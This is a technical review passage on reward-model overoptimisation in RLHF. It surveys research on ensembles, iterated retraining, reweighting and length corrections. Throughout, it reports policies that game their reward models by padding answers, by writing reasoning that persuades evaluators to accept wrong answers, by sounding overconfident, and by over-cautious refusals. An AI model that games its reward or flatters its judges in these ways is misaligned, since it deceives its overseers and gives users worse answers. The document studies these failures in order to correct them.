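The proof starts from the covariance formula for the gain in true reward. It bounds the difference between two policies' true rewards by a constant times the typical difference between the scores they were fitted to, measured on the reference policy's responses. In the worst case, the constant is exp(2M/β)/β, where M is the largest absolute score. With M = 6 and β = 0.5, the constant is about 53 billion, so the guarantee is of little use for an ensemble of five under a weak penalty.

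In the earlier four-response example, suppose all five members of an ensemble overrate the padded answer by 1.5 points, but only one overrates the rare answer, scoring it 6 while the others correctly score it −2. The rare answer's average score is then −0.4. At β = 0.5, fitting the policy to the average instead of to that one member raises the mean true reward from −1.44 to 0.46. Adding more members that overrate the padded answer by the same amount would never raise it to the 0.76 that correct scores allow.

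The theorem applies whatever the source of the shared bias. A spurious correlation in the data and a common way of extrapolating would both be part of r̄.

Afrin and Shihab prove that the members' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If every member gives a response 3 points, its true reward could be 3 with no error, or 1 with a shared error of 2. Detecting the error takes an outside measure of quality or further assumptions. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) acknowledges that its own method, which uses ensembles to find poor responses with high scores, can miss a response that all the reward models overrate.

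### A simulation where ensembles did better

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion with the gold-model design. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses, and the researchers trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models that differed only in the fine-tuning seed. They ran the experiment with correct labels and again with a random 25 percent of the labels reversed.

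They compared three ways of combining the scores. The first takes the mean. The second, worst-case scoring, takes the lowest score, so a response scores well only if every reward model rates it highly. The third takes the mean and subtracts a multiple of the variance, which penalises responses on which the reward models disagree.

With worst-case or variance-penalised scoring, best-of-n showed no overoptimisation even at n = 12,500. Ensembles raised the final gold reward above the average single model's by about 30 percent when the labels were correct and about 75 percent when they were noisy. Simply averaging the members' scores still led to overoptimisation with noisy labels, because one member's large error can raise the average.

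PPO was harder to control. The two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation but prevented it only with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

Coste and colleagues also measured the variance between ensemble members' scores during PPO. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean score, but only about 20 percent when the reward included a variance penalty. Policies trained on the mean were evidently finding responses that some members overrated and others did not, which is good evidence for out-of-distribution errors in the simulation.

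The design made shared errors less likely than they are with human data. Labellers with a common taste can teach every reward model to favour the same feature, which randomly reversed labels don't do. The pairs also came from the policy's starting model, so the reward models had been trained on the kind of response that the policy wrote at first. The gold model can't reveal errors that it shares with the proxies. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and inspected the outputs, which is how they noticed the lists.

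Fu and Xue (2026), in *UMM-RM*, also found limits to ensembles when they trained policies with PPO against four-member ensembles built on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model. Their own method, which trains several specialised sub-networks inside one reward model and then merges them, generally reached higher gold scores than the ensembles, though its scores also fell after peaking. The gold model was trained on the same preference data as the other reward models, so errors common to all of them would not show up in these results.

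### Where shared errors come from

Errors can overlap heavily even between models from different developers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine language models on about 1,000 labelled items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would predict fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ into an effective number of independent judges:

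J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Difficult items or wrong answer keys could explain some of the overlap. But the errors also skewed toward one label, with about half of the unanimous errors being incorrect answers of "contradiction".

In Afrin and Shihab's tests, four learned judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. In a separate test on grade-school maths problems, Afrin and Shihab tried every possible combination of five judges, using best-of-32 selection. Averaging all five clearly reduced how much the chosen answer's score was overstated, but it raised the share of correct answers by only 2.8 percentage points over a single judge (95 percent interval 0.3 to 5.8). The small model that wrote the answers solved only 3 percent of the problems, so the judges often had no correct answer to choose.

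Shared preference data can't be the only cause, because judges can make the same errors without it. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model on maths problems and rewarded it when evaluators judged its answer correct. The evaluators were language models from four families, and the researchers did not train them on a common set of preferences. Accuracy rose at first, but late in training it fell while the average reward kept rising.

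The policy had learned to write kinds of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted even when the answer was wrong. In a similar run with a single evaluator, the policy wrote phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". One of the four evaluators was the policy itself, which changed during training, but the other three stayed fixed. Pretraining on similar text may have given the evaluators the same weakness.

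A pretrained network can also cause errors that only the reward models built on it share. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour responses written by the language model they were built on, or by related models, even after accounting for their preference data. Combining reward models from different families should reduce this kind of error, and may do the same for the differences that Christian and colleagues found between Llama and Gemma.

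The clearest evidence that these mistakes come from the preference data is in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (Kumar, He and colleagues, 2025). They trained reward models from seven pretrained networks on Reddit answers ranked by upvotes. They then compared an answer with a copy that had a short opening added, such as "I am a woman." A reward model built on Llama 2 and trained on legal advice preferred the copy with that opening 98.8 percent of the time.

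Before this training, the networks had different preferences among such openings. For example, Falcon preferred "I am hispanic." to "I am white.", while Flan-T5 had the opposite preference. Afterwards, the reward models had similar preferences, most consistently on gender. The direction of this shared error depended on the dataset, since models trained on Anthropic's preference data instead generally preferred the answer with no statement of gender.

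Kumar and colleagues note that people don't normally write this way, so the openings were probably also unfamiliar to the reward models. Training on the same preference data can thus lead models with different pretraining to extrapolate in the same direction. If separately trained reward models overrate the same response, that is evidence that they aren't extrapolating arbitrarily, but the response may still be out of distribution.

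## Does retraining on the policy's own responses stop the exploitation?

If a reward model overrates the policy's current responses, developers can collect labels on those responses and retrain the reward model. This is called iterated or online RLHF, and whether it stops the exploitation depends on what caused the error.

New labels should fill a gap in coverage, but they will repeat the error if the labellers themselves like the exploited feature.

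A correlation may also have arisen only from which responses people happened to compare. In the earlier example, the more informative response was always the longer one, so the labels determined only the sum of the points for informativeness (a) and length (b), a + b = 0.405. A policy that exploits length writes long responses that are no more informative than short ones. If labellers care only about information, they will choose the longer of two such responses half the time, which makes b = 0 and a = 0.405. If they like length for its own sake and choose the longer response 60 percent of the time, b comes out at 0.405, and the reward model keeps rewarding length.

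Successful retraining is therefore compatible with both explanations. Failure suggests that the labellers share the error, but it can also have other causes.

### Four rounds of retraining in a simulation

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used the gold-model design to track overoptimisation over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset of chatbot requests. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it with PPO.

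They varied three design choices. The reward model could learn from the latest pairs, from all pairs so far, or from a fixed-size sample of pairs from all rounds. The policy could train on the latest reward model's scores or on a combination of scores from all the reward models so far. Each round of policy training could start from the original fine-tuned model, from the latest policy, or from a blend of the previous round's starting and final weights.

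In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that divergence, whichever pairs the reward model was trained on. The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed each round, but most methods improved little after the third. Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Training on all the pairs collected so far worked best, partly because it gave the reward model four times as much data by the end. When the reward model was trained on only the latest pairs, it had no more data than in the first round, yet the policy no longer collapsed. So labelling the policy's newer responses helped even without increasing the amount of training data.

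Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, since averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. In every round, the two distributions diverged as the policy's responses became unlike those in that round's preference data. This fits the out-of-distribution explanation, although a policy that kept adding a spurious feature could produce the same divergence.

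Combining reward models from different rounds did no better than using the latest one when the models had 70 million parameters. With 160 million, ensembles came close to the results of training on all the data. The starting point of the policy mattered more:

| Where each round of training starts | Result over four rounds |
|---|---|
| Original fine-tuned model | Least overoptimisation |
| Blend of earlier weights | Improvement on average, but no recovery in badly overoptimised runs |
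| Latest policy | Overoptimisation again in round two, and mean gold reward no higher than zero in rounds three and four |

The same way of choosing preference data worked when training started from the original model, so the data don't explain the failure in the last row. Wolf and colleagues attribute it to a loss of variety in the policy's responses. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy still produces, so a policy may keep producing responses that exploit the old flaw even after the reward model has learned to score them correctly. To test whether new labels repaired a reward model, researchers should therefore use it to train a new policy from the original model.

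### How retraining can reinforce an error

Retraining can also fail when every label is correct. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, argue that it can even strengthen the errors that the policy exploits. They treat each round as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model then adapts to the policy's responses. A policy that anticipated this would maximise

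effective reward = proxy reward + the response's effect on future scores

The second term measures how training the reward model on the response would change the policy's average score. If the reward model overrates the response, an accurate label will tend to lower that average, so the term is negative and discourages the policy from writing the response.

Ordinary iterated RLHF leaves this term out. In each round, the policy shifts toward responses that the reward model overrates, and these responses then dominate the data for the next reward model. In experiments with small networks, Gauthier and colleagues found this kind of failure especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. Adding an approximation of the missing term prevented it in those simulations and with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

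Retraining can fail if the reward model is too simple, as in the earlier length example. That model multiplies a response's word count by a single weight, w, but people prefer the longer of two ordinary responses and the shorter of two very long ones. Retraining only on very long responses changes w from about 0.008 to −0.0081. The policy then writes the shortest responses it can, and retraining on labels for those makes w positive again. Training on equal numbers of ordinary and very long pairs makes w zero, which removes the incentive to change length, but the model still doesn't learn that people prefer a middle length.

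### Reweighting the old labels

New labels are expensive, and Ackermann and colleagues proposed a correction in 2025 that needs none. Their method, off-policy corrected reward modelling, works as follows:

1. Train a reward model on the reference policy's responses in the usual way, and train the policy against it for 100,000 samples.
2. Give each existing pair a weight according to how much more likely the current policy is than the reference policy to write its two responses.
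3. Fit the reward model again, multiplying each pair's loss by its weight.
4. Continue training the policy with the new reward model, using the current policy as the new reference for the KL penalty. Then repeat from step 2.

For a pair of responses y1 and y2, the weight is

weight = [π(y1|x) · π(y2|x)] / [π_ref(y1|x) · π_ref(y2|x)]

If the current policy is three times as likely as the old one to write one response in a pair and twice as likely to write the other, the pair's loss is multiplied by six. On average, the weighted loss on the old pairs equals the ordinary loss on pairs that the current policy would write.

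Ackermann and colleagues proved that, with enough pairs and a limit on the size of the weights, the refitted reward model approaches the best one of its kind for the current policy. They add that this doesn't guarantee an optimal policy.

The method corrects the form of covariate shift in which the reward model is too simple to fit every region at once. In the small simulation described earlier, where the reward model had only four hidden units, three rounds brought the policy close to the optimum while ordinary PPO stalled. But the method can't create labels for responses that are missing from the data. If no response in the dataset has more than 300 words, reweighting won't show what people think of 1,000-word answers.

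Another difficulty with language models is that the weights vary enormously. Suppose the current policy gives every token in a pair of 50-token summaries a probability 10 percent higher than the reference policy did. The weight is 1.1^100, or about 13,800. If every probability is 10 percent lower, the weight is about 0.00003. A few pairs would therefore determine the whole fit, and the reward model would learn the noise in their labels.

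To reduce this variance, Ackermann and colleagues used a formula that keeps the ratio below 10, then raised the result to the power 0.001. No pair can therefore have a weight above 1.0023, and a pair that the current policy is a billion times less likely to write still has a weight of 0.98. The method as tested on language models thus weights the pairs almost equally.

It nevertheless did better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The table gives win rates against reference answers, as judged by the gold model that also supplied the labels:

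| Task and policy | Ordinary training | One refit | Two refits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three runs and the others come from one run each.

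Much of the gain seems to come from the moving KL reference. In a single run with Pythia 1B, ordinary PPO won 59.6 percent of comparisons. Moving the reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5 percent. The full method, which also refits the reward model, reached 68.6 percent with one refit and 71.7 percent with two. Refitting therefore added one to four points, but the full method's results varied across repeated runs with a standard deviation of two to three points.

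Even that small gain may not come from the weights. Refitting with nearly equal weights is close to training a second reward model on the same data, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that separately trained reward models disagree about responses far from that data. Replacing the reward model partway through training could therefore stop the policy from exploiting errors peculiar to the first one. A refit with exactly equal weights would test this, but the ablations don't include one. Stronger weights didn't consistently help. The win rates were 74.3, 70.0, 74.3 and 72.2 percent with powers of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03, respectively.

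### Why a gain without new labels would be stronger evidence

Labeling the policy's own responses trains the reward model on responses that were unfamiliar to it, and also supplies counterexamples to a spurious feature. If exploitation then stops, either change could be the reason. Reweighting the existing data adds no information about what people prefer, so an improvement has fewer possible explanations.

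Reweighting can't fix exploitation caused by the labellers' own taste. If they chose padded answers in the original pairs, the weighted pairs still favour padding. Reweighting also can't separate two features that always occur together. When every longer response is also the more informative one, the data determine only the sum a + b, whatever weight each pair has. If reweighting alone helped, that would show that the data already contained the right information but gave it too little weight, as the covariate-shift account predicts.

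Spurious features could still play a part if the data contain some exceptions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs compare a long response with a shorter one that is just as informative. If a policy that pads its answers is ten times as likely to write those pairs, reweighting raises their share of the total weight from 5 percent to 34 percent. The refitted model will then rely less on length, although it still has only 50 noisy labels to learn from. In this case, a spurious feature becomes harmful because the policy's responses change, and reweighting corrects the problem.

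Ackermann and colleagues' simulation with four hidden units provides this stronger kind of evidence because it used the full weights. Their language-model results are weaker evidence because the weights were almost equal and the KL reference also changed.

### Feeding the policy's activations to the reward model

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, from January 2026, also updates the reward model without new labels. Its method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's last-layer activations as additional input when scoring a response. A small attention module extracts information from these activations and combines it with the reward model's representation of the text.

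After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt and treats them as a preference pair. It trains only the attention module and the final scoring layer on these pairs. A second term in the loss spreads the scores within each group of responses further apart.

The researchers tested R2M with Llama 3 8B on chat, using a benchmark that adjusts win rates for length, and with Pythia 2.8B on summaries:

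| Reward model during training | Chat win rate | Summary win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer updated, no activations | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

When random noise replaced the activations, the chat win rate fell to 25.4 percent, so the activations evidently helped. Chat answers were slightly shorter with R2M than with a frozen reward model.

R2M may not correct the errors that the policy exploits. In the paper's example of such exploitation, the reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies, and the policy kept producing them until training collapsed. R2M uses the reward model's own scores to decide which response in a pair is better. If an apology scores highest, R2M labels it as the preferred response and trains the reward model on the same error again. The paper doesn't test R2M on this case.

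The activations could help detect such cases. The researchers sorted responses by hand into exploiting and normal ones and measured how similar their activations were, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.67 among exploiting responses and 0.75 among normal ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups. A reward model could use this difference if its training data showed which group was worse, but pairs ranked by the model's own scores don't show this.

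With Llama, the accuracy of R2M's reward model on a fixed test set also rose from 72.3 to 78.6 percent. This suggests that the reward model improved in general. Showing that it had adapted to the policy's changing responses would have required measuring its accuracy on responses from late in training.

### What simulated labels leave out

A gold model's labels are correct by definition, so these studies can't show what happens when labellers favour a feature other than quality. The narrowing gap that Wolf and colleagues found shows that retraining can correct errors caused by poor coverage or by chance correlations in the responses, but not that it would correct flattery if labellers enjoyed being flattered.

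Ackermann and colleagues repeated their summarisation experiment with labels from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, instead of the gold model. The win rate rose from 57.0 percent with PPO to 70.4 percent with two refits. But GPT-4.1 nano was also the judge, so the switch doesn't remove the problem that any feature it favoured regardless of quality would count as quality in both training and evaluation. It had one detectable bias, a slight preference for whichever response came first, which the researchers corrected for in the evaluation by showing it each pair in both orders.

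Neither study did so, but a simulation could include labellers' taste by adding a bonus for length to the gold score when labelling pairs and leaving it out when judging the policy. Retraining should then remove the reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses but not its preference for length.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) works out how a systematic shift in raters' judgements would affect the policy. With β at 0.1 in the exponential formula, a shift of 0.2 points in the difference between two responses' scores multiplies their relative odds by 7.4. New labels from the same raters under the same conditions would contain the same shift. The paper notes that nobody has yet measured the size of this effect in real RLHF systems.

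### Retraining with human labels

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its responses, and used the comparisons to train the next reward model and policy. They wanted more data on high-scoring responses so that the reward model would be better calibrated on them. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained only on the original data. Bai and colleagues also worried that RLHF makes a policy's responses less varied, which limits what the new data can cover.

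Sometimes a few labels are enough to curb exploitation. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) describes how the developers of InternLM2, an open language model, looked for exploited patterns during PPO and added preference pairs aimed at each one. Between 20 and 100 pairs largely stopped a given pattern. A gap in the data could explain why so few pairs were enough. A spurious feature could too, since Zhang and colleagues created a preference for lists with a similarly small share of pairs. The developers had to notice a pattern before they could correct it, whereas professional annotators used a slower method and labelled responses more broadly.

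In the earliest of these studies, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting labels on the policy's responses and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. For Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71 percent of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's responses. The policy trained without new labels often wrote inaccurate summaries. For two simpler tasks, continuing a text in a cheerful or a descriptive style, retraining made no clear difference.

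Retraining didn't stop the summarising policies from copying whole sentences out of the source. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copied sentences as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. If so, each new batch of labels would have rewarded copying again. But copying is an easy way to be accurate, so the labellers may have been partly right to favour it.

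The labellers' standards seem to have differed from the researchers'. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time but with the hired labellers only 46 percent. Ziegler and colleagues warn against evaluating a policy with the same labellers who trained it, because the policy may have learned to exploit quirks in how they judge. Their 71 percent figure has this weakness. It shows that retraining corrected errors the labellers could see, but it can't reveal errors they kept rewarding.

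## Does removing a rewarded feature stop the exploitation?

If a policy exploits its reward model through one spurious feature, removing that feature from the reward should raise the true reward. The removal may have little effect if the reward model also makes other errors, or it may push the policy towards exploiting those errors.

The earlier four-response example can produce either result. Its reward model overrates the padded answer by 1.5 points and the rare, odd answer by 8. Suppose the developers notice the padding and correct only that score:

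| | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean true reward before the correction | 0.39 | −1.44 |
| Mean true reward after the correction | 0.47 | −1.58 |
| Probability of the rare answer before | 2.1% | 77.1% |
| Probability of the rare answer after | 2.6% | 84.8% |

The new score for the padded answer is correct in both columns. When β is 1, most of the probability that the padded answer loses goes to the ordinary and better answers, but when β is 0.5, most of it goes to the rare answer.

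A rise in true reward would support the spurious-feature explanation but would not rule out the out-of-distribution one. This is because a policy that stops padding also writes answers closer in length to those in the preference data, where the reward model is more reliable.

### Giving length its own score

In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) built a reward model with two outputs. They trained both on the same preference data and added loss terms that pushed one output to correlate with length and the other not to. They discarded the length output before reinforcement learning, so the reward came only from the other output.

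Language models that judge answers often favour long ones, so a plain win rate could hide ODIN's benefit. Chen and colleagues therefore trained policies under many settings and compared the best scores at each response length. At equal length, policies trained with ODIN scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model, even though the researchers tried more settings with the ordinary model. Subtracting a fixed amount of reward per token also helped, but less. A stronger KL penalty kept answers short but lowered their scores.

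Two later attempts to reproduce the benefit, both described by Lamparth and colleagues, went less well. Bu and colleagues (2025) found that an ODIN policy won 28 percent of comparisons with an ordinary policy and lost 31 percent. Its answers were shorter (206 tokens against 261), so a judge biased toward longer answers would have favored the ordinary policy. Kim and colleagues (2026) measured a length-adjusted win rate of 12.2 percent for ODIN and 19.0 percent for the ordinary policy. But their ODIN policy also did worse than the model it started from, so the training run may have failed.

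Bu and colleagues also tried keeping the length output and weighting it according to the prompt. The resulting policy won 37 percent of comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 28 percent, and its answers averaged 228 tokens. This is from a single run, but it fits the evidence that people want longer answers to some questions. Removing length entirely also loses whatever it correctly indicated about quality.

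### Subtracting a fitted effect

Developers can also correct a reward model after training it. Huang and colleagues (2025) fit a smooth curve that predicts the score from the response's length, then subtract the prediction from each score. Fein and colleagues find the direction that separates long responses from short ones in the reward model's final activations, and remove it from those activations.

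Lamparth and colleagues tested both corrections on five reward models. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the best. The curve reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score across the five reward models from 0.316 to 0.037, when answers to all prompts were pooled.

Best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, though, so only the correlation among those answers matters. The table shows this correlation for chat prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark. The length-adjusted win rates compare the answers chosen with and without each correction, so 50 percent means no change.

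| Reward model | Correlation before | After subtracting the curve | After removing the direction | Win rate, curve | Win rate, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
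| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Subtracting the curve turned three mild preferences for longer answers into preferences for shorter ones. The average absolute correlation with length within prompts rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, even though the correlation across prompts fell almost to zero. Removing the direction worked better, with win rates above 50 percent for four of the five models.

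The Allen Institute model is the exception, because its choices got worse even though removing the direction brought its correlation with length close to zero. Its slight preference for shorter answers may have been useful, or the direction may have carried other information about quality.

The corrections made little difference on grade-school maths problems, with two exceptions. Removing the direction raised the accuracy of the DeBERTa model's choices from 32.8 to 36.4 percent, and subtracting the curve lowered the Allen Institute model's accuracy from 71.5 to 67.9 percent. Huang and colleagues had reported much better results in their own tests of their method, including gains of 7 to 9.5 points in length-adjusted win rate when they trained policies on the corrected scores. The retest used the default correction strength for every reward model, and tuning it might have avoided the reversals.

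### Fixes that don't name the feature

Developers can correct for length only because they know about it. Some newer methods try to remove spurious features without being given a list of them. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* splits the reward model's internal representation into two parts and computes the score from only one of them. A second network learns to predict people's preferences from the unused part, and training makes that prediction as hard as possible. The two parts together must still contain enough information to reconstruct the original representation.

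The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter policies on maths problems with PPO and measured how many final answers were correct:

| Reward model | GSM8K and MATH | Five other maths datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Standard | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| Built to discard irrelevant information | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| Trained to contrast good and bad solutions | 72.5% | 88.5% |
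| Split representation | 74.0% | 89.6% |

The split representation did best, but the contrastive method achieved most of its gain without separating spurious features from real ones. The reward model built to discard irrelevant information led to severe overoptimisation, so filtering the representation can also backfire.

In a more direct test, the researchers added the opening "Sure, here is the response:" to 80 percent of preferred chat responses and 20 percent of rejected ones in the training data. In the test set, they added it at random to both kinds of response. The standard reward model was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained without the phrase, while the split model lost 1.7 points.

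It isn't obvious why the split should work, because the training objective contains no information about which predictors are spurious. If length predicts the labels, training keeps it in the scored part of the representation and removes it from the unused part. A separate term that compresses the scored part may remove features that add little to the prediction, but a strong spurious feature should remain.

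The same limit applies to the method Duan, Rong and colleagues propose in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026). They write the score as a sum of non-negative factors and train the model to keep most of them near zero. They report much less overoptimisation. They combine the two explanations of the cause, attributing the reward model's wrong extrapolation beyond its training data to noisy labels and shortcut features.

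### Adding pairs that differ only in the feature

Changing the data gives the reward model the information that it lacks. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, add "ties", which are pairs of equally good responses that differ only in spurious features. Each response in a tie is equally likely to carry the "preferred" label. If m is the gap between the two scores, the average loss on a tie is

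−½ [log sigmoid(m) + log sigmoid(−m)]

This loss is lowest when the gap m between the two scores is 0, so training pushes the scores together. The push is proportional to tanh(m/2), which is 0 when the scores are equal, 0.46 at a gap of 1 and 0.91 at a gap of 3. Training on ties that the model already scores equally has no effect, so Moya and colleagues pick the ties with the largest gaps.

They tested this with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained directly on preference data. In one task, the model chose between two hotels. Price, distance and star rating, plus some noise, determined which was better, while seven other fields, such as the building's age, were only correlated with quality. The test data reversed those correlations. Accuracy on the reversed data was 74.6 percent with 500 randomly chosen ties and 92.1 percent with the 500 ties that had the largest gaps. In a second task,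 where emojis accompanied the safer response, the figures were 59.3 and 68.4 percent.

The researchers' analysis supports the prediction that more data of the same kind doesn't remove a spurious feature. However, to make a tie, someone still has to identify the spurious feature and find a way to change it without changing quality. The tests also measured choices between existing responses, not the quality of what a policy writes.

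### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues tested what happens to a policy's other behaviour when developers penalise length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on prompts from UltraFeedback, a chat dataset, using the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The algorithm was GRPO, one of those that compare each answer's score with a group average. The KL coefficient was 0.02, and the reward was

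reward-model score − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

They trained every policy for 600 steps, using λ = 0, 4 and 8 with four random seeds for each value. Besides length, they measured several things, including performance on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and TriviaQA, which asks general-knowledge questions without offering options. For TriviaQA, the policy also had to state the probability that its answer was right.

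| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean response length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Mean stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 26% | 25% | 30% | 41% |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended. At λ = 8 the policy also became more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA, while its MMLU accuracy did not change. Its stated confidence also became less informative, as the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 72 to 65 percent. Sycophancy showed no clear trend.

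Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change rather than ordinary reward training. The researchers call this bias substitution, meaning that correcting for one spurious feature makes the policy exploit another.

A length penalty could plausibly make a model's answers sound more confident. Earlier studies found that models often write longer answers when they are uncertain, because they add qualifications, and that reward models score confident answers higher. Dropping the qualifications reduces the length penalty and makes the answer sound more confident, which also raises its reward.

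However, falling accuracy accounts for 15 of the 19 points by which the gap between mean confidence and accuracy grew, from 24 points at λ = 0 to 43 at λ = 8. Sounding surer doesn't by itself make answers less accurate. The researchers also didn't test whether the reward model relied more on stated confidence in the penalised policy's responses, which would be direct evidence for their mechanism.

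This reward model has other errors that a policy could exploit. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit in which Wang and colleagues (2026) rewrote responses without changing their length. The reward model favoured 10 of 17 suspect properties that a stronger language model disfavoured, including invented supporting details and triple spaces between words. Few responses in a preference dataset can contain triple spaces, so the preference for them looks more like a bad extrapolation than a learned correlation. Removing one spurious feature could therefore lead a policy to exploit an out-of-distribution error instead.

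### Was the penalty a fair test?

The experiment is weak evidence about removing a rewarded feature, because the penalty went further and favored short answers. At λ = 8, an answer that is 25 tokens longer loses 2 points. If the reward model's scores follow the Bradley–Terry scale, the longer answer must be good enough to win 88 percent of comparisons without the penalty just to tie with the shorter one. In the best-of-n test, the same reward model had only a mild preference for length, with a correlation of 0.13. The penalty replaced it with a strong preference for brevity, and responses ended up 22 tokens shorter than before training.

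There was also little exploitation for a penalty to stop. Without one, responses grew by only 12 tokens and TriviaQA accuracy didn't fall. A 256-token cap on training responses limited how much padding the model could add.

The runs with λ = 4 come closer to a fair test, because they kept length near its starting value. Their TriviaQA accuracy was 52 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 47 to 57, which includes the unpenalised runs' 56 percent. At λ = 8 the interval is wide, from 29 to 52 percent. The penalty clearly reduced accuracy only where it was excessive, and the size of the reduction varied a lot between runs.

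A better test would start from a policy whose padding has been shown to make its answers worse. The researchers would estimate how much the reward model prefers longer answers to the same prompt and subtract only that preference from the reward. They would also judge the policy's chat answers directly, since trivia questions measure only part of what a chat policy should do well.

Lamparth and colleagues cite one result that more closely supports the claim that exploitation can continue through another feature. Miao and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters using PPO with a fixed length penalty. The policies' win rates still declined late in training, and the remaining exploitation took the form of over-cautious refusals. However, Miao and colleagues showed the refusals only through examples and didn't compare how often they occurred with and without the penalty.

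### Why a fixed test set can't show whether a fix worked

Developers usually measure how much a reward model depends on length on a fixed set of responses, then choose the correction that removes this dependence, so the correction is guaranteed to work on those responses. But the policy exploits the corrected reward on its own responses, where length may correlate with different properties, so the correction may not remove the dependence there.

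A simplified version of the construction in Lamparth and colleagues' proof shows how this matters. Suppose the proxy reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations, and the true reward is quality alone. The three features are normally distributed in the reference policy's responses, and β is 1. Removing length from the reward then changes the policy's average for each remaining feature by

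−(that feature's correlation with length in the reference policy's responses)

If long answers tend to be good ones, the reward for length was helping to select good answers, and removing it lowers quality. If long answers tend to be hesitant, removing the reward for length raises confidence. Four reference policies give four different results:

| Length and quality | Length and confidence uncorrelated | Length and confidence correlated at −0.4 |
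|---|---|---|
| Correlated at −0.3 | Quality rises by 0.3, confidence unchanged | Quality rises by 0.3, confidence rises by 0.4 |
| Correlated at 0.3 | Quality falls by 0.3, confidence unchanged | Quality falls by 0.3, confidence rises by 0.4 |

The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in all four cases, and every score that developers could compute from that test set is the same too. Developers therefore cannot use these scores to distinguish a fix that worked from one that moved the bias elsewhere or removed useful information.

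The theorem assumes that the test responses don't come from the reference policy. If they do, and developers know each response's true reward, the covariance formula described earlier can predict the change before training, except for the effect of responses too rare to appear in the sample. Standard reward-model benchmarks use responses from other sources, so the theorem applies to them.

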